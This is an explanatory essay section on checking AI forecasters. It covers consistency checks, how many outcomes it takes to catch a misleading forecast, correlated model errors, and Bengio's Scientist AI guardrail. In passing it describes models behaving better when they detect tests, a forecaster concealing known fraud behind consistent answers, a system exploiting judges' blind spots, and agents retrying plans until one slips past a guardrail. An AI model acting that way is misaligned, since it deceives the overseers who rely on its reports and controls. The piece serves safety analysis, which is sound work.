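*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) offers a way to extrapolate from a test to a larger number of prompts. For each test prompt, overseers estimate the probability that the model's answer would show the behaviour, even if that probability is too small for the behaviour to show up in a few samples. They then measure how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of prompts. As an invented example, suppose the highest probability is one in a million among 100 prompts, one in 100,000 among 1,000 prompts and one in 10,000 among 10,000 prompts. If the pattern continues,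 a million prompts will include one with about a 1 percent chance of producing the behaviour, and the developer can prepare for it before release.

The forecast depends on real users' prompts resembling the test prompts, and on the pattern continuing well beyond the data. Evaluation awareness adds another source of error. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, every estimated probability of bad behaviour is too low, and extrapolation carries that error into the forecast.

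More realistic tests should reduce that error. OpenAI now forecasts misbehaviour by simulating deployment on traffic from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. Models will still sometimes suspect a simulation, because they do so even during real work. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found such suspicion in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic. They therefore recommend that evaluators take misbehaviour in a test seriously even when the model says the test is a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model has said it is in a test, because it may behave differently elsewhere.

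## Checking forecasts from a system more accurate than its checkers

People can't check a forecaster more accurate than they are by comparing its answers with their own. If a system gives a bank a 5 percent chance of failing and the regulator's analysts say 20 percent, the system is probably closer to the truth. But the analysts would see the same disagreement if the system's forecast were mistaken or deliberately misleading. They can still check whether its forecasts are consistent with each other, and score them once the outcomes are known.

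### Consistency checks

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 that an event will happen and 0.5 that it won't, and will trade at those prices. Someone can sell it two contracts, one for 60 cents that pays $1 if the event happens and one for 50 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The seller collects $1.10, pays $1 on one of the contracts, and keeps 10 cents either way. At least one of the probabilities must be wrong, and a checker can tell this without waiting for the outcome.

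Other rules of probability work the same way. Two events together can't be more likely than either one alone, and their joint probability can't be lower than the sum of their separate probabilities minus 1. If the system gives a recession a probability of 0.8 and a bank failure 0.4, it must give both together between 0.2 and 0.4. A conditional forecast narrows this range to a single number, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). If the system also gives the bank a 0.45 chance of failing in a recession, it must give both together 0.36.

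*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tested whether forecasts from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were logically consistent. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but GPT-4's sum was off by more than 0.2 in 11 percent of cases, compared with 53 percent for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was less consistent on conditional forecasts. The probability that two events both happen can be computed from these forecasts in two ways that should agree, but GPT-4's two results differed by more than 0.04 in 59 percent of cases.

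Greater skill does not remove such errors entirely. The same researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human player. Rotating a board without pawns or castling does not change the game, but it moved Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6 percent of 200,000 positions. An amateur could tell that at least one of the two evaluations was wrong. A targeted search found up to nine times more failures than random sampling.

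*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. It scored violations of ten consistency rules by the guaranteed profit a trader could make from them, then compared these scores with Brier scores on resolved questions. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

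| Rule | Questions from forecasting platforms | Questions written from news |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Limits on "A or B" | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional rule looks like a useful stand-in for accuracy when outcomes are years away, and the researchers have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028. But they compared only a few models, and stronger models tend to do better at everything. Error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with the Brier scores, with coefficients of 0.55 and 0.38.

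Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove the profit a trader could make from their inconsistencies, the forecasts passed more of the checks they had been adjusted for, but didn't reliably become more accurate or do better on other checks. Fluri and his co-authors had earlier found something similar when they prompted GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite. Large inconsistencies between a question and its opposite fell from 11 to 3 percent, but large differences between paraphrases of the same question rose from 12.5 to 17 percent. A developer who trains a model on the checks therefore makes them less useful as a test.

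Current models pass most simple checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven of them harder ones. In some questions, a source of unknown reliability reported a claim. Each model gave the probability of the claim directly and, in separate conversations, the parts needed to calculate it:

P(claim) = P(careful source) × P(claim given careful) + P(careless source) × P(claim given careless).

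GPT-6.1 Sol's two results differed by 1.5 percentage points on average and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The differences were larger for Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5, and remained when Potash reworded the questions. Every model's average error was higher where its two results differed a lot than where they nearly agreed, by a factor of 2.2 to 4.8. Part of this increase is automatic, since two different answers to one question can't both be right, but checkers can still use the gap to pick out forecasts that need a second look.

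### Consistent but wrong or dishonest

A forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes the check on opposites but fails the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. A more sophisticated forecaster can pass every rule and still be wrong. In Potash's test, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were about four times as far from the correct probability as from the model's own calculation, measured in log-odds. Some of that error was hard to avoid, because many questions described the evidence only in words such as "usually".

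Consistency doesn't rule out dishonesty either. Suppose a system has found signs of fraud at a bank and puts the bank's chance of failing at 30 percent, but conceals this by answering every question as if the accounts were honest. Its answers will obey all the rules above because they all rest on the same assumption, even though that assumption is false. It might give failure 5 percent, survival 95 percent, and failure combined with a recession no more than 5 percent. No consistency check can expose this, but the false assumption also distorts the system's answers to related questions, such as whether the bank will restate its profits next quarter, and some of those questions will resolve soon.

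### How many outcomes it takes to catch a misleading forecaster

To compare two forecasters, checkers can take the difference between their Brier scores on each question. If these differences have a standard deviation s and a true average d, an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent significance level requires about

n = 7.85 × (s/d)²

independent questions. With a standard deviation of 0.15 and a gap of 0.01, that is about 1,800. ForecastBench, at 500 questions every two weeks, would supply them in about two months, though they would take longer to resolve.

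Suppose a system gives a misleading forecast on one question in a thousand, such as reporting 0.1 when its actual estimate is 0.8. Each misleading forecast worsens its expected score on that question by about 0.5, but its average score changes by only 0.0005. Detecting that change would take about 700,000 questions, or more than 50 years of ForecastBench rounds.

Even this assumes that the checkers can compare the system with an honest forecaster of equal skill. If their best comparison is a human panel that an honest system would beat by 0.01, the misleading answers reduce that lead to 0.0095. The system still scores better than the panel, so its score gives no one a reason to investigate.

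Misleading answers are much easier to detect when checkers know which topic they concern. If they are all about whether a new AI model is safe to release, checkers can score those questions separately. If misleading answers worsen the score by an average of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, about eight of them would be enough to detect the problem. But they could take years to resolve, and if a warning leads a developer to cancel a release, there is no outcome to score. Some questions come up only once, such as whether a particular strike would start a nuclear war. A system's record on inflation figures and elections is almost no evidence that it will answer that question honestly.

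### Asking several models

Checkers could also have several models review each forecast and investigate when the models disagree. Suppose three models each miss 10 percent of false forecasts. If their misses are independent, all three miss 0.1 percent of false forecasts. If half of each model's misses have a shared cause, such as the same planted news report, all three miss at least 5 percent.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Their errors were far from independent, with an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people. At a correlation of 0.77, averaging the forecasts of three equally good models reduces the error variance by 15 percent, and averaging any number of them reduces it by at most 23 percent.

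That figure probably overstates how many mistakes the models share. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so it includes luck that affects every forecaster. Two perfect forecasters would always give the same probability, so their errors would have a correlation of 1.

Models' errors still overlap heavily on questions with fixed answers, which avoid this problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.83, depending on the measure, between the errors of 15 small models on estimation questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on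 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote could not show which one was right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. This makes it harder to check a superhuman model against others nearly as good. Other forecasting models have the same problem. According to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), combining Covid forecasting models would have cut error by 97 percent relative to a simple baseline if the models had been unbiased and independent, but it cut error by 34 percent.

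Checkers may get more from a weaker model with different data than from a second strong one. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes research in which discussion made groups of different models more accurate but did not help groups of copies of one model. Agreement among copies is especially weak evidence of honesty, because they would share any dishonest habit the model had learned.

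### When people judge the outcome

Scoring also depends on whoever records the outcome. A thermometer can settle a question about temperature, but a person has to decide whether a peace deal "held" or an AI model was "safe". A system trained on those decisions learns to predict them, even when they differ from the facts.

Suppose a piece of software has a 30 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw. Judges find half of such flaws and never report one that isn't there, so they will report a flaw with probability 0.15. If developers score forecasts against the judges' verdicts, a forecast of 0.15 has an expected Brier score of 0.1275, and a forecast of 0.30, the true probability, has a worse expected score of 0.15 (lower is better). The forecaster that gives 0.15 also looks perfectly calibrated, because judges report a flaw in 15 percent of such cases. If a system knows that a flaw exists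 and that the judges will miss it, it gets the best score by forecasting 0.

A more skilled system can exploit more of its judges' blind spots because it understands the judges better. Replacing human judges with a language model doesn't solve the problem. Paleka and colleagues resolved their news questions with an AI search service, which had an error rate below 5 percent in their tests. A forecaster that made the same mistakes as the service would gain from each one.

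One remedy is to investigate a random sample of cases much more thoroughly and train only on those. If the thorough investigation reveals nine in ten flaws, the best-scoring forecast in the example rises from 0.15 to 0.27. But the developer then has far fewer training cases, and this method can't help with flaws that no investigation would reveal.

### Combining human and model forecasts

The best way to use a model's forecast may be to move an existing forecast part of the way towards it, rather than trusting it fully or ignoring it. If the existing forecast is g and the model's is f, the combined forecast is g + λ(f − g), where λ is the weight on the model. This improves accuracy when the model tends to differ from the existing forecast in the direction of the truth, even if the model is less accurate overall.

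*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested whether four open models without search tools could improve existing forecasts on 4,974 resolved questions. The existing forecasts came from markets, crowds and statistical models, and had a Brier score of 0.0757 after calibration. The best language model scored 0.0946, 25 percent worse. Combining the existing forecasts with language model forecasts, using weights learned from earlier questions, gave a score of 0.0732, which was 3.35 percent better than the existing forecasts alone (95 percent interval: 1.8 to 4.9 percent). The improvement was almost as large on a later set of 1,173 questions, but it was not statistically significant.

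The models contributed most to combined forecasts on questions where few people had forecast. Their combined weight was 0.20 in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the fewest participants and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. If a crowd says 0.70 and the models say 0.55, the combined forecast is about 0.67 with the first weight and 0.70 with the second. On Polymarket, the gain from adding the models was too small to distinguish from zero. Showing the models the existing forecast first roughly halved the value of combining the two, so a second opinion is more useful when the prompt leaves that forecast out.

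These weights came from thousands of resolved questions, and someone using a new model has no such record. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) works out when that person can still be sure to benefit from the model. If the model's errors don't tend to go in the same direction as the person's, its forecasts need only some minimum correlation with the truth. If they do, the model has to be better, or the person worse, by enough to make up for the overlap. On real forecasting and social science data, human and model errors did tend to go in the same direction. Asking models to look for what others had missed reduced the overlap but did not consistently remove it.

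Most people take a model's advice when they see it. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants moved about 65 percent of the way towards a forecast from a company's AI and 55 percent towards one from a personal AI or a human expert, though the margins of error overlap. People don't seem very good at telling when not to take the advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right and had no significant effect when it was wrong.

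Flawed advice can still improve people's forecasts. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), an experiment with 991 people, included an assistant deliberately designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates. People who used it forecast significantly better than people who used a weaker model that gave no probabilities. Excluding one unusual question, the gain was 29 percent with this assistant and 41 percent with a well-designed one.

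Experienced forecasters may be more careful. Spiro checked 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched and found no clear sign that the crowd had moved towards the models' errors. However, the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. People can also rely too little on good forecasts. American intelligence agencies barely used forecasts that were probably better than their own reports.

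Harford points to benefits of forecasting that accuracy scores don't measure. Making a forecast forces experts and decision-makers to think through what could happen, and taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. People who only read a machine's probability lose that practice, and may eventually lose the skill they need to notice when the machine is wrong.

### Scientist AI

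Since outside checks are weak, another approach is to build a forecaster that is less likely to mislead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would estimate how likely statements are to be true without pursuing goals of its own. It could serve as a guardrail on other AI systems by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause a particular harm. If the probability is too high, ordinary software would block the action. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing the idea. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

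*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that the predictor it describes would be safe. The predictor trains on a fixed set of data and is never rewarded for the effects of its published forecasts, which removes the incentive to cause outcomes. The data also separate claims from facts by treating "the inspector wrote that the software is safe" as an observation and "the software is safe" as a hypothesis that might explain it. Users can then ask whether the software is safe instead of asking for the inspector's verdict. Training penalises inconsistent probabilities, so a false explanation would have to fit with the other probabilities the system assigns.

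The paper proves a limit on the risk:

probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group with about the same training error, before training makes some predictors more likely than others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false safety estimates or very large errors, and that C is small because training never rewards harm.

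The theorem therefore reduces the safety question to two quantities that are hard to check. It doesn't cover mistakes from too little data, deliberate misuse, interactions between several predictors, or harms that one moderate error could cause. The step that separates claims from facts so far has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm.

Critics doubt that a powerful predictor would stay free of goals. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* objected that it would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that errors in its picture of the world could have the same effect as goals. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that success would lead to the same alignment failures as with agents. Bengio and colleagues reply that a hidden goal would have to appear in the system's written explanations or in a pattern of errors that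 training penalises. But they concede that the system could have beliefs it can't put into words, and that the problem of extracting all of a model's knowledge is still unsolved.

A predictor without goals can still be part of an agent. Anyone can ask it which action is most likely to achieve some aim and have a program carry out the answer. Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he could have communicated the "non-agentic" idea better, and the 2026 paper states that its guarantees don't prevent such uses.

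A guardrail would also raise many false alarms. Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, ten of which are harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99 percent of harmful actions and 0.1 percent of harmless ones. It would stop nearly all the harmful actions, along with about 1,000 harmless ones. If the predictor overestimates rare risks as much as current models did in simulated cities, the guardrail would block far more harmless actions. Developers would be tempted to raise the threshold for blocking, but they couldn't easily tell whether that was safe, because nobody finds out what a blocked action would have done.

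Agents that can revise a rejected plan are a bigger worry. If the guardrail misses 1 percent of harmful plans and its misses are independent, an agent that tries 100 versions has a 63 percent chance of getting one through. A deliberate search for the guardrail's weaknesses could do better, as it did against the chess program. The surrounding software would have to limit an agent's retries and alert a person after the first few refusals.
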